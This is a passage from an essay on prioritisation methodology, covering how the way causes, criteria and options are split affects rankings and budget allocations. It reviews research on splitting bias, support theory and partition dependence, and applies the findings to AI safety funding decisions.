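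The other point is that when progress on a problem does little good until the last piece is in place, as in developing a vaccine, the parts have no separate scale. Suppose a system for catching deceptive AI models is useless unless it has both a reliable probe and a procedure for acting on the probe's warnings. A rater who gives each part the full value of the system counts that value twice, and giving each part half is arbitrary. It would be better to score the system as one option, even if different teams would build the two parts.

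### Is a cause the right unit?

Issa Rice came to doubt the concept of a cause after trying to organise more than 100 causes for a wiki in 2018. Supporters can make a cause look bigger or smaller by changing what it includes. For example, one could compare animal welfare with a single line of theoretical AI research, with technical AI safety, with AI safety including policy, or with everything that reduces existential risk. Someone could even define a cause as "the most valuable actions", which would rank first by definition without helping anyone decide what to do.

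Rice also imagined a dispute in which a cause's supporters cite its best projects and its opponents cite its worst. The two sides could agree about every project and still disagree about the cause. Rice didn't know whether people really argue this way. Grouping projects into causes might be justified because learning a field lets an evaluator judge many projects at once. The boundary of a cause would then match someone's expertise but, as Rice noted, it would also depend on what the evaluator already knows.

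The philosopher Michael Plant argued in his doctoral thesis that a cause is only as promising as the best available intervention in it. People can only fund attempts to solve a problem, so anyone who compares two causes must have some solutions in mind, at least implicitly. Applied to AI safety, this means ranking a research agenda by its best project.

Plant still allows a quick first pass over whole problems. An evaluator can drop a problem if it is tiny, if others will solve it anyway, or if nobody can solve it. Otherwise the evaluator has to look at solutions. Plant warns that the evaluator may not know about the best solution and may never return to a problem after dropping it.

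The main reply to Plant is that a cause's other strong interventions matter too. Suppose one cause has only one good intervention, which does 12 units of good with its first $1 million and nothing after that. A second cause has ten interventions that each do 8 units for $1 million. A donor with $1 million should choose the first cause. A donor with $10 million should put $1 million into the first and $9 million into the second, for a total of 84 units. For the larger donor, the second cause is clearly more important, even though the best intervention is in the first.

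People also differ in what they are good at, so the best intervention overall may not be the best one for a particular person. Some investments, such as training researchers or building shared tools, can help many projects across a field, including ones nobody has thought of yet. An evaluator may also have good reason to expect strong interventions in a field before knowing what they are.

Plant accepted that one could compare several top interventions instead of only one, but maintained that this still requires looking at interventions. The two sides are therefore fairly close, and much of their remaining disagreement depends on the decision being made. Plant seems right about a safety funder choosing its next grant, since it can compare projects directly. But a funder deciding whether to hire an interpretability specialist for five years has to judge interpretability as a field, because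 the specialist will find most of the projects after being hired.

A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* takes a similarly practical view, treating causes as clusters of solutions that people can draw at any level: international development, global health, malaria, malaria nets, or nets in a particular village. 80,000 Hours picks causes that are useful for planning a career, and Open Philanthropy picked ones in which its grantmakers could usefully specialise. Narrow clusters allow more precise choices but go out of date sooner. A student can reasonably plan to work on a cause in ten years, but the best solution will probably have changed by then.

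### Neglected solutions in crowded problems

If people already spend a lot on a problem, its ITN score will be lower, and so every solution to it will look less promising. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that this can hide good opportunities, and that people should assess how neglected each solution is. Its main example is nuclear war. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on prevention, but only a small fraction of this on limiting the damage from a nuclear winter, for instance by researching ways to produce food without sunlight.

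The essay acknowledges that the approach has drawbacks. There are more solutions than problems, including some that nobody has thought of yet. It is also easy to misjudge which solutions are neglected. The essay's second example is protecting rainforests, which it says only a few organisations work on. A commenter replies that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions of this kind.

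Another commenter points out that a solution may be neglected for a good reason, especially in a field where many people have looked for good ideas. The commenter, who works in biotechnology, was interviewing at a start-up that uses aptamers, molecules that recognise and bind to other molecules. The company had almost no competitors among makers of aptamer biosensors but a great many among makers of tests. A new kind of deception probe could likewise look unfunded even though it would compete with every other method of catching a deceptive model. Low spending on a narrow technique is therefore weak evidence of an opportunity unless the rater also checks spending on its substitutes.

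### Three kinds of prioritisation

Rethink Priorities' *Doing Prioritization Better* (2025) asks how much effort effective altruists put into each kind of comparison. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on several causes, estimated how many full-time staff at ten organisations worked on each:

| Type of work | What it ranks | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-cause prioritisation | Interventions in one cause | 198.1 | 89.4% |
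| Cause prioritisation | Causes | 19.5 | 8.8% |
| Cross-cause prioritisation | Interventions from different causes | 3.95 | 1.8% |

The estimates are rough and come mostly from staff pages and short conversations. A few organisations dominate the smaller categories. The Global Priorities Institute, which studies foundational questions, accounts for 15.8 of the 19.5 staff who compared causes, and Rethink Priorities itself accounts for 3.3 of the 3.95 who compared interventions across causes.

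The shares also depend on how causes are divided. Rethink Priorities recognises three: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. It originally classified about three of the relevant staff at 80,000 Hours under cause prioritisation, one under cross-cause and one under within-cause. It moved all five to within-cause after 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AI. Under the original classification, the shares would have been about 88%, 10% and 2%. That is a small change, but a finer list of causes could make a bigger one. If AI safety, the welfare of AI systems and AI-enabled coups were separate causes, anyone comparing them would be doing cause prioritisation. The broader finding would probably still hold, because few of these people compare AI safety with malaria nets or animal welfare, whichever list is used.

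Each kind of comparison has weaknesses, according to *Doing Prioritization Better*. Comparisons within a cause benefit from specialist knowledge and common measures. Health researchers can compare two malaria programmes by the cases they prevent, without agreeing on how much an animal's suffering matters. But specialists can spend years comparing malaria nets with malaria vaccines and never ask whether the money would do more good for farmed animals. They may also favour whatever is easy to measure in their field.

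Comparing across causes can identify a better use of money in any cause, and may reveal projects that help with two problems at once. Because the comparison spans causes, it also requires weighing very different outcomes against each other, such as saving a child's life and slightly lowering the risk of human extinction. A small change in the moral assumptions behind these weights can reverse the ranking.

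One reason to compare whole causes is that there are fewer of them, but the main reason is that a list of interventions includes only what its compilers thought of. Rethink Priorities imagines people who list every neglected tropical disease they can think of and leave out AI. Such a large omission is less likely if people first ask which broad problems matter. It can also be easier to estimate how much the world would gain from preventing dangerous AI than to predict what one project would contribute, much as it can be easier to model the climate than the weather.

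Comparisons of causes can come down to competing vague intuitions, and they tend to overlook practical obstacles. AI safety may score very highly as a problem but lack experienced organisations and projects that are ready for funding. Mistakes in comparing causes are also more serious than mistakes in comparing interventions, because they can rule out a whole class of interventions.

These arguments suggest using a broad list to search for options and a more specific one to choose between them. A safety funder could use a list of agendas to check whether it had overlooked an entire area, then compare specific projects. The broad list would be useful even if nobody ranked it.

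Comparing causes is less informative when interventions vary more within each cause. Suppose interventions in one cause do 10 units of good on average and those in another do 8, with normally distributed values. If the standard deviation within each cause is 1, a random intervention from the first cause beats a random one from the second 92% of the time. If it is 5, this falls to 61%, and knowing the cause is little help in identifying the better intervention. *Doing Prioritization Better* favours comparing causes when most of the variation is between them, and comparing interventions across causes when individual interventions differ enormously.

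Nobody seems to have settled which case is closer to the truth, even in global health. Under *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, one commenter cites estimates that giving cash to the global poor does about 100 times as much direct good as extra consumption in rich countries, and that malaria nets do at least 1,000 times as much. If the figure for nets is 1,000, then on a logarithmic scale the choice to help the global poor accounts for two-thirds of the gain, and the choice of nets over cash for one-third. Another commenter replies that HIV drugs and malaria nets, both used in poor countries, have differed by roughly a hundredfold. The variation within an AI safety agenda is even harder to estimate.

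Rethink Priorities concludes that effective altruists may be badly misallocating their research effort. The staffing figures alone can't show this, because each cause contains many interventions to evaluate, while a few good researchers may be enough to compare three causes. To show a misallocation, one would need to know how much decisions would improve if a researcher moved from one kind of work to another, which Rethink Priorities lists as a question for future study. It also leaves open whether a cause's high rank reflects its average intervention or its best ones.

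### A fund that compares funds

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among other giving funds in its three main causes. Rethink Priorities argues that donors pay for specific things, such as malaria nets or lobbying for cage-free laws, and never for "global health" in the abstract. Ideally, it would compare those interventions directly, but for now it compares the funds that support them, because it can't yet assess a wide range of interventions itself and the funds already vet their own grants.

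A fund's score reflects the marginal cost-effectiveness of the interventions it supports. Rethink Priorities estimates how much good extra money would do in each fund today, and how quickly this would decline as the fund received more. It breaks each estimate down by six time periods and eight attitudes to risk, then applies 14 worldviews with different moral and empirical assumptions. From these, it recommends a split of an assumed $200 million. A split suits options of unequal size better than a ranking, because a fund can receive some money without coming first, and the model can stop adding money when returns fall.

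A fund is also a more definite option than a cause. Another $1 million for a fund will go to projects that its managers choose, and their past grants give some idea of what those will be. But a fund's score combines the promise of its area with the skill of its managers, and promising areas without a suitable fund don't appear at all. Rethink Priorities included only funds for which it could obtain or model cost-effectiveness data, and left out areas that it lacked the experience to vet.

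Choosing a better unit doesn't remove the moral disagreements either. Rethink Priorities confirmed to a commenter that funds for reducing catastrophic risks score very highly under any worldview that gives meaningful weight to effects more than 500 years away. Those effects don't decide the whole allocation because some of the 14 worldviews give them no weight. A comparison confined to AI safety would avoid the trade-offs between humans and animals, but it would need funds that each specialise in one agenda, because a fund that supports both interpretability and evaluations would get a single score for the two.

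## Experiments on splitting criteria in multicriteria analysis

Funders usually score the options they rank on several criteria, and someone has to decide how finely to divide those criteria. Since the late 1980s, decision researchers have tested in experiments whether this choice changes the weights people give. It often does, although some people seem to avoid the effect, and researchers have proposed different explanations for it.

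### Two ways to weight a value tree

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, describes two weighting procedures. In hierarchical weighting, people weight the general objectives against each other, then the criteria within each objective, and the analyst multiplies each criterion's weight by its objective's weight. The table below uses the numbers from Pöyhönen's example with invented labels for a safety funder.

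| Objective | Weight | Criterion | Weight within the objective | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.30 | Cost | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| | | Available staff | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Risk reduction | 0.70 | Accidents | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| | | Misuse | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| | | Loss of control | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In non-hierarchical weighting, people see only the five criteria and weight them all at once. The weight of risk reduction is then the sum of the weights of its three criteria. Someone with consistent views should arrive at the weights in the last column either way.

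*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) compared five ways to ask people for weights. In direct weighting, people write down the numbers themselves. In SMART, they give 10 points to the least important criterion and score the others relative to it. In swing weighting, they imagine an option that is at its worst on every criterion and pick the criterion they would most like to move to its best level. That criterion gets 100 points and the rest get fewer. In the tradeoff method, people adjust one of two imaginary options until they like both equally, and the analyst works out the weights from their answers. In AHP, people compare criteria in pairs, just as they do options, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. With every method, the analyst then normalises the weights, rescaling them to add up to 1.

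### What happens when an objective is split

In 1988, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt published one of the first experiments on splitting. Students weighted value trees with three objectives divided into three to six criteria. An objective tended to receive more weight when it had more criteria. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) found 15 studies of how value trees and weighting procedures affect people's judgements. The five that focused on splitting all reported a difference between the weights of split and unsplit objectives.

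A change in weights doesn't always change a decision, because an option that is best on every criterion wins with any weights. Alam, Islam and Biswal (1994) therefore also looked at the final ranking. They used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) and asked people from various backgrounds to weight criteria, both whole and split, for choosing a school. People generally gave more weight to criteria that were described in more detail, and this changed the order of the schools.

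Most of this evidence comes from non-hierarchical weighting, but level-by-level weighting has a similar problem. According to Marttunen and colleagues, people seem to avoid giving the main objectives very high or very low weights. Each objective's weight is then divided among its criteria, so a criterion ends up with more weight when its objective has only one or two. An objective also tends to receive more weight when it appears higher in the tree.

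### Starting from equal weights

The shortcut of starting from equal weights and adjusting too little is the basis of a model that Jacobi and Hobbs proposed in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007). A simple formula captures the idea:

stated weight = a × true weight + (1 − a) × 1/n

Here n is the number of items that people weight together, and a is how far they adjust, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* similarly models experts' probabilities as a weighted average of their actual beliefs and several starting points.

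Suppose a funder cares equally about two criteria, A and B, so each has a true weight of 0.5. An analyst splits B into four equally important parts, each with a true weight of 0.125, and the funder weights all five criteria at once. If the funder starts from equal weights of 0.2 and adjusts only halfway toward the true weights, A gets 0.35 and each part of B gets 0.1625, so B gets 0.65 in total.

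Now suppose the funder is choosing between two options, and each scores the same on all four parts of B.

| Option | Score on A | Score on B | Total with true weights | Total after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.75 |
| Second | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The first option should still win, but it loses even though the funder's values and the scores haven't changed. Splitting B into only two parts would also have reversed the ranking, because it would raise B's weight to 0.58, and the second option overtakes the first once that weight passes 0.56. With four parts, the funder would have to make more than 81% of the full adjustment to choose correctly.

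Level-by-level weighting would prevent this mistake, because the funder would first weight A against B, where the equal starting point happens to be correct. But suppose the true weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A funder who starts from equal weights and adjusts halfway toward the true ones would give B 0.35, however many parts B has. That is still too high, but closer than the 0.5 B would get if the funder weighted all five criteria at once.

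Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic criteria for expanding the electricity system. Each employee did this twice, once level by level and once all at once. The results supported the model, and they are useful because the participants worked in the industry, while most of the other experiments used students. But nobody can observe a person's true weights, so the model estimates them from the stated ones. A good fit shows that the stated weights follow the expected pattern, but it doesn't establish that people begin with equal weights.

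*Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) also found a pull towards equal weights when 146 university students weighted criteria for choosing a mode of public transport. The pull was weaker with level-by-level weighting in all five methods tested, as the formula would predict. It was also weaker in AHP and the best-worst method, which compares each criterion with the most and least important ones, than in SMART, swing weighting and dividing a fixed number of points.

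Marttunen and colleagues cite the 1988 experiment as evidence against this tendency, because the students didn't spread their weights evenly, and the ratio between their largest and smallest weights grew with the number of criteria. This rules out people giving everything the same weight, but it is weaker evidence against partial adjustment. In the example above, the largest and smallest weights are equal before the split, but afterwards the largest is more than twice the smallest, even though the funder adjusts only halfway.

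A different explanation, which goes back to the 1988 study, is that people pay too little attention to the gap between a criterion's worst and best levels, even though the importance of that gap should determine the criterion's weight. The gap usually matters less for part of a criterion than for the whole, so people should give the part a smaller weight, but they may not reduce the weight enough.

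Swing weighting is meant to help by asking about this gap directly. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, report that people respond more to these gaps under swing or tradeoff weighting than when asked simply how important a criterion is, but still less than they should. Morton and Fasolo both consider the simple question about importance meaningless and refuse to answer it. But swing weighting was also one of the methods with the stronger pull towards equal weights in the experiment by Rezaei and colleagues, so a method that helps with one of these problems can do worse on the other.

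### Averages can hide what individuals do

Most of the early experiments reported average weights for large groups. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) objected that these averages don't show what individuals do. Averages also tend towards equal weights for reasons unrelated to a mental shortcut. If one person gives two criteria weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each, although neither person weighted them equally.

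Pöyhönen gives an example from a later experiment, with two objectives divided into two and four criteria:

| | Second objective, weighted directly | Second objective, sum of its four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| One participant | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The group shows a large splitting bias, but this participant was almost perfectly consistent. The group averages are also close to what equal weights would produce (0.50 for one of two objectives and 0.67 for four of six criteria).

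The objection is limited, though, because averaging can't create a gap of 0.17 when the same people do both tasks. If every participant gave the second objective the same weight in both, the two group averages would match, so at least some participants must have been inconsistent. But the average doesn't show whether everyone raised the weight by 0.17 or half the group raised it by 0.34 while the other half was consistent. These cases would call for different remedies.

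*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001) then looked at individuals. They did change their weights when the researchers split an objective, but the objective's total weight could go down as well as up. This is hard to reconcile with the formula above, because if a person weights all the criteria at once and always adjusts by the same amount, splitting an objective can only raise its total weight. The formula may still describe the average person well, but it can't describe everyone.

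Their own explanation is that people's numbers mostly reflect the order in which they rank the criteria, and much less how strongly they prefer one to another. The analyst then normalises the numbers, so each weight depends on how many criteria are on the list.

Suppose someone using swing weighting thinks criterion A is slightly more important than criterion B and gives them 100 and 90 points. B's weight is 90/190, or 0.47. The analyst then splits B into four parts, all less important than A. Someone who answers in steps of ten will give A 100 and the parts 90, 80, 70 and 60. B now has 300 of the 400 points, so its weight rises to 0.75.

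The same habit can lower a weight. Suppose that a person using SMART gives A 10 points and B 20, so B's weight is 0.67. The analyst then splits B into two parts, each less important to the person than A. The person gives the parts 10 and 20 points and gives A 30, so B's combined weight falls to 0.5.

The 1997 comparison of methods provides direct evidence that people answer in this way. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recruited 407 people over the internet, mostly students, who weighted criteria they had chosen themselves for comparing jobs. The methods produced different weights, which the researchers attribute to people choosing from a limited set of numbers. In Pöyhönen's example, someone might give four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70 points under SMART, but 70, 80, 90 and 100 under swing weighting. After normalisation, the most important criterion has a weight of 0.50 under SMART and only 0.29 under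 swing weighting.

These differences often didn't change the decision. All the methods produced the same full ranking for 56% of participants and the same top job for 69%. For the remaining 31%, the top job depended on the method.

Some methods produce splitting bias even when people are perfectly consistent. In SMARTER, a simplified version of SMART, people only rank the criteria, and a formula turns the ranking into weights. With two criteria, the first gets 0.75 and the second 0.25. If the analyst splits the second into four parts that all rank below the first, the first gets 0.46 and the four parts get 0.54 in total. The criterion that the person considers less important now has more than half the weight. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warned about this kind of method.

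### Does instruction help?

Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether telling people about splitting bias is enough to remove it, as it might be if the bias came only from carelessness. University students and local residents weighted several differently structured value trees for a real problem, how to regulate the water in a Finnish lake and river system. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all of the residents showed it, and the total weight they gave to a group of criteria grew in proportion to the number of criteria in it.

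A master's thesis that Hämäläinen supervised, *Structuring Effects in Environmental Decision Models*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. The lake was Päijänne, and the residents came from Asikkala, on its shore. Participants entered their weights in a spreadsheet after receiving instructions meant to prevent the bias. The bias was about as large for environmental criteria as for economic ones, so it doesn't seem to depend on how people feel about a particular topic.

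The difference between the two groups suggests that experiments on students can underestimate the problem among other people. That matters for public decisions, where analysts often want the views of local residents. The difference doesn't show how much the instructions helped, because the students may already have been better at this kind of task. AI safety researchers are probably more comfortable with numbers than the average resident of Asikkala, so they might do better, but nobody seems to have tested them.

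Learning the weighting method in more depth may reduce the bias more than a warning does. Pöyhönen reports a small experiment in which people who knew more about the method showed less bias, but calls the results very preliminary because the groups were small. *There is hope in attribute weighting* (2000) later published the study. Marttunen and colleagues cite it, together with the lake study, as evidence that the bias can persist even after instruction. Both interpretations can be right if teaching reduces the bias without removing it.

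None of these experiments gave people the help they might get in a real analysis. Pöyhönen suggests that an analyst check for the bias during the process by asking what happens if someone divides a criterion, then discussing any inconsistency with that person. *Value contribution of trifluridine/tipiracil with bevacizumab* describes a similar check with an expert panel in Catalonia that was assessing a treatment for bowel cancer. The panel first divided 100 points level by level, then rated every criterion and sub-criterion from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked whether the results were similar. Such a check can reveal an inconsistency, but somebody still has to decide which answer to believe.

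Researchers have paid less attention to splitting bias in recent years. In *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on how cognitive biases affect multi-attribute value methods. Sun tests four biases other than splitting bias, including anchoring on numbers or criteria that the procedure supplies. Evidence from practice is also limited, although Marttunen and colleagues looked for effects of value trees in 61 applied analyses.

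### From criteria to safety interventions

These experiments all split criteria rather than options, so they apply most directly to a safety funder who scores options on weighted criteria. If the funder divides "reduces risk" into accidents, misuse, loss of control and theft of models, but leaves "feasibility" whole, risk reduction may receive more weight than the funder intended. Ambitious options would then move up the ranking and practical ones down. Some research fields already set priorities with weighted criteria. For example, the protocol *Determining essential priorities for future investigation* describes a plan for specialists in interventional oncology (image-guided cancer treatment) to rank research questions using criteria they have weighted with the swing method.

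The bias distorts weights, so it can't have affected the safety ranking by O'Brien and colleagues, who didn't ask their experts for any.

The experiments split criteria, whereas dividing interpretability into seven sub-areas splits an option. Criteria weights must add up to 1, so giving more weight to one objective leaves less for the others. Option ratings don't have this constraint, so the experiments give no reason to expect an option's rating to rise just because someone has divided it.

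The comparison is closer when people divide a budget or 100 points among research options, because these amounts do have to add up to a fixed total. Morton and Fasolo regard splitting bias as one case of partition dependence, which suggests that interpretability would get more if it had seven lines on the form. But the value-tree experiments didn't test this, and the size of the effect could be quite different. A funder dividing real money has to consider what each project costs, which people weighting criteria don't have to do.

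Morton and Fasolo also describe a problem that could work against broad agendas: when organisations score projects for value and divide by cost, small projects tend to rank above large ones. This pattern appeared in the scores that the research division of a large technology company gave its scientific projects, especially on the vaguer criterion of "strategic fit". Raters may not increase their scores enough for bigger projects, or some small projects may really be better value because they are nearly finished and most of their costs are in the past. But decision makers often rejected the rankings because they seemed to favour small projects too much, which suggests that the scoring was at least partly responsible. If safety funders score options in the same way, a $20 million interpretability programme could look like worse value than a $200,000 probe project simply because its score isn't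 a hundred times higher.

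## Experiments on splitting events, budgets and goods

Psychologists and economists have also split the things people judge, including the causes of an event, the lines of a budget, and public goods such as disaster relief. These experiments are closer to a ranking of safety options than the value-tree experiments, which split the criteria people use.

### Possible causes and outcomes

A fault tree is a diagram that groups the ways a system could fail into branches. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start, with branches such as a weak battery, a defective ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems". People imagined 100 such cars and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Presenting one branch as two increased the total importance people gave it. Adding detail to the tree made little difference.

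Another group saw a tree with three of the seven main branches missing. The causes on those branches still existed, so their share should have moved to "all other problems". Only part of it did, and people spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. If a safety funder lists ten agendas and an "other" category, people will probably give too little to whatever the list leaves out.

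Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as against an alternative A, is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s is support, meaning how strong the evidence for each description seems. Suppose H consists of two possibilities, H₁ and H₂, that cannot both be true. The theory then assumes that

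s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

In the unpacking effect, naming the two possibilities can remind people of evidence they would have overlooked, and assessing each one separately can add more. Suppose a serious AI accident next year has a support of 30 and no accident has a support of 70, so the judged probability of an accident is 30%. If naming two kinds of accident raises their support to 40, the probability rises to 40/110, or 36%. If naming several reasons why no accident would happen instead raises the support for no accident to 90, the probability falls to 30/120, or 25%.

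In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. People might have taken the researchers' choice of causes as a hint, so another experiment ruled this out by having participants take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

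Naming an event's parts does not always raise its estimated probability, though. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that naming typical examples had no effect and that naming unusual ones lowered the estimate. For example, people thought death from disease was less likely when the description listed pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis before "any other disease". Perhaps the unusual examples made them picture a narrower category. The original support theory cannot explain the lower estimates, because it assumes that describing the same event in more detail never reduces its support.

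Six studies in Redden and Frederick's *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011) found that extra detail can make an event seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. A longer description is harder to take in, and people seem to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report conditions in which separate estimates for a complete set of outcomes total less than 100%. They attribute totals both above and below 100% partly to differences in the evidence that people call to mind.

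These results apply most directly when experts judge whether an agenda is likely to succeed, as in the health-research method that Rudan describes. Describing interpretability by listing its most obscure projects first could lower the agenda's score, even if the description ends with "and all other work on model internals". Ratings of how much good the agenda would do might not be affected in the same way.

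### Separate lines matter more than named parts

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, separated the effect of naming parts from the effect of giving each part its own line. They asked people how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would rank first in the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Spelling this out as Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford or another school did not raise the estimate, but the total rose when people assessed each of these on its own line.

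Fox and Clemen argue that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little, much as Jacobi and Hobbs proposed for the weights on criteria. Their estimates therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided, an effect called partition dependence. In one experiment, MBA students with training in probability estimated where two stock indices would close the year. One set of four ranges had a single range for values of 4,000 or below, and the other set divided those values into three. Each student used the last digit of their phone number to decide which index went with which set, so they could see both sets and knew that the pairing was arbitrary.

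In another experiment, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise decision analysis, predicted the society's size in five years. Half of them were given five ranges, one of which was "more than 1,000" members. The rest also had five ranges, but four of those covered sizes above 1,000.

| Outcome | Estimate on one line | Total over several lines | Totals if every line were equal |
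|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 25% and 75% |
| NASDAQ index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% | 25% and 75% |
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27% | 20% and 80% |

The students rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0 out of 10, and the typical student gave each range the same probability. They rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7, and the effect there was half as large.

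The adjustment formula from the value-tree experiments can be used to compare these results roughly. By that formula, the Jakarta answers show no adjustment away from equal probabilities. The NASDAQ answers fit people who believe the true figure is 25% and adjust halfway towards it. The decision analysts' answers fit people who believe it is about 9% and adjust three-quarters of the way. This treats the median answers of different groups as if they came from one person, so it can't show how much any individual adjusted, but it suggests that expertise reduces the effect without removing it.

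Even the wording of a question can suggest a partition. Fox and Rottenstreich asked University of Chicago undergraduates how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. The first wording seems to have made students think of two outcomes (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't), while the second made them think of seven, one for each day. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's answers still depended on the partition when they could express their uncertainty as a range, by giving lower and upper probabilities.

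A safety panel would face a similar task if it had to divide 100% among the agendas most likely to prevent a catastrophe. Listing seven sub-areas of interpretability would probably raise the total for interpretability, especially among people who know little about the field. Part of that increase could be reasonable if the panel trusts whoever wrote the list and infers that a field with many entries has a lot going on. The phone-number experiment shows that such inferences can't be the whole explanation, because nobody could learn anything about a stock index from a digit in their own phone number.

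### Dividing money over a menu

Americans who save in 401(k) plans, a common kind of workplace pension, choose how to divide their contributions among a menu of investment funds. Benartzi and Thaler (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, argued that some savers follow a "1/n strategy", putting an equal share into each of the n funds on offer. They asked university employees in Los Angeles to divide imaginary retirement savings between two funds:

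| Funds on offer | Average share in the stock fund | Overall share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks; bonds | 54% | 54% |
| Stocks; a balanced fund (half stocks, half bonds) | 46% | 73% |

People put roughly half their money into each fund, although this meant holding far more in stocks in the second version. An exactly equal split was the most common answer in both versions, but only 34% of people chose it in the first and 21% in the second.

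Benartzi and Thaler also examined 170 real retirement plans. On average, 62% of the funds on offer were stock funds, and nearly 62% of the money was in stocks. Plans with a larger share of stock funds tended to have a larger share of their money in stocks.

Huberman and Jiang's *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* (2006) challenged this conclusion with the records of 572,157 individual savers in more than 600 plans. The menus ranged from 4 to 59 funds. Savers typically used three or four funds however long the menu was, and fewer than 0.5% had money in every fund. On menus of more than ten funds, the share of stock funds on offer did not correlate with the share of contributions that people put into stocks. On shorter menus the two did correlate, which may mean that the menu influenced people, or only that a short menu left them with less choice.

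These records also show that averages can mislead. Stock funds made up about 66% of the average saver's menu and received about 67% of the average saver's contributions, nearly the same match that Benartzi and Thaler had found. But 34% of savers chose only stock funds, and 13% put nothing into stocks. Huberman and Jiang's evidence is stronger on what savers did because it follows individuals, but it provides less evidence about lopsided menus. Stock funds made up between 56% and 77% of the menu for more than 90% of savers.

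Of the 20,268 savers who joined a plan in 2001 and used between two and five funds, about a third split their money roughly evenly among the funds they chose. A reviewer dividing a budget among the 105 sub-areas in the map by O'Brien and colleagues might likewise choose a handful and split the money evenly among them. Interpretability's division into seven sub-areas would then matter less than whatever brought a sub-area to the reviewer's attention. On a list of five or ten options, where people can consider every option, the number of options given to a topic could matter much more.

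### The level at which people divide evenly

Grouping the same options differently can change how people allocate money among them. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment by Langer and Fox in which MBA students divided savings among a stock fund, a bond fund and a real estate fund. One company sold two of the funds and another sold the third. The students first divided their money between the companies, then between the funds. Real estate received a median of 38% when it was the only fund at its company, but 20% when it shared a company with bonds and 24% when it shared one with stocks. Langer and Fox found the same effect with simple lotteries and real payoffs.

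A safety budget could depend on grouping in the same way. If a funder divides money equally among interpretability's seven sub-areas and domain-specific evaluation's four, each sub-area gets about 9%. If the funder first divides it equally between the two categories, each interpretability sub-area gets about 7% and each evaluation sub-area gets 12.5%. Dividing by category first stops a category from gaining money by having more sub-areas, but it makes each sub-area's share depend on how many others are in its category.

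Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found similar effects even when people had a clear reason to favour some recipients. Participants divided financial aid among college freshmen according to family income. Families with incomes up to $75,000 received 96% of the aid when they were split across five of the six income brackets, but 48% when they were grouped into one. The researchers had told participants that the brackets were arbitrary and that they could give any bracket 0% or 100%. Participants gave the most to the poorest bracket with both sets of brackets, so they considered need, but they also spread money across the brackets they were shown.

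Fox, Ratner and Lieb also asked people to divide an inheritance among six grandchildren, two from one son and four from another. When people divided the money directly among the grandchildren, 84% gave every grandchild the same amount and 8.5% gave each son's family the same amount. When people first divided it between the two families, the figures were 67% and 25%. Treating the grandchildren equally and treating the families equally are both defensible.

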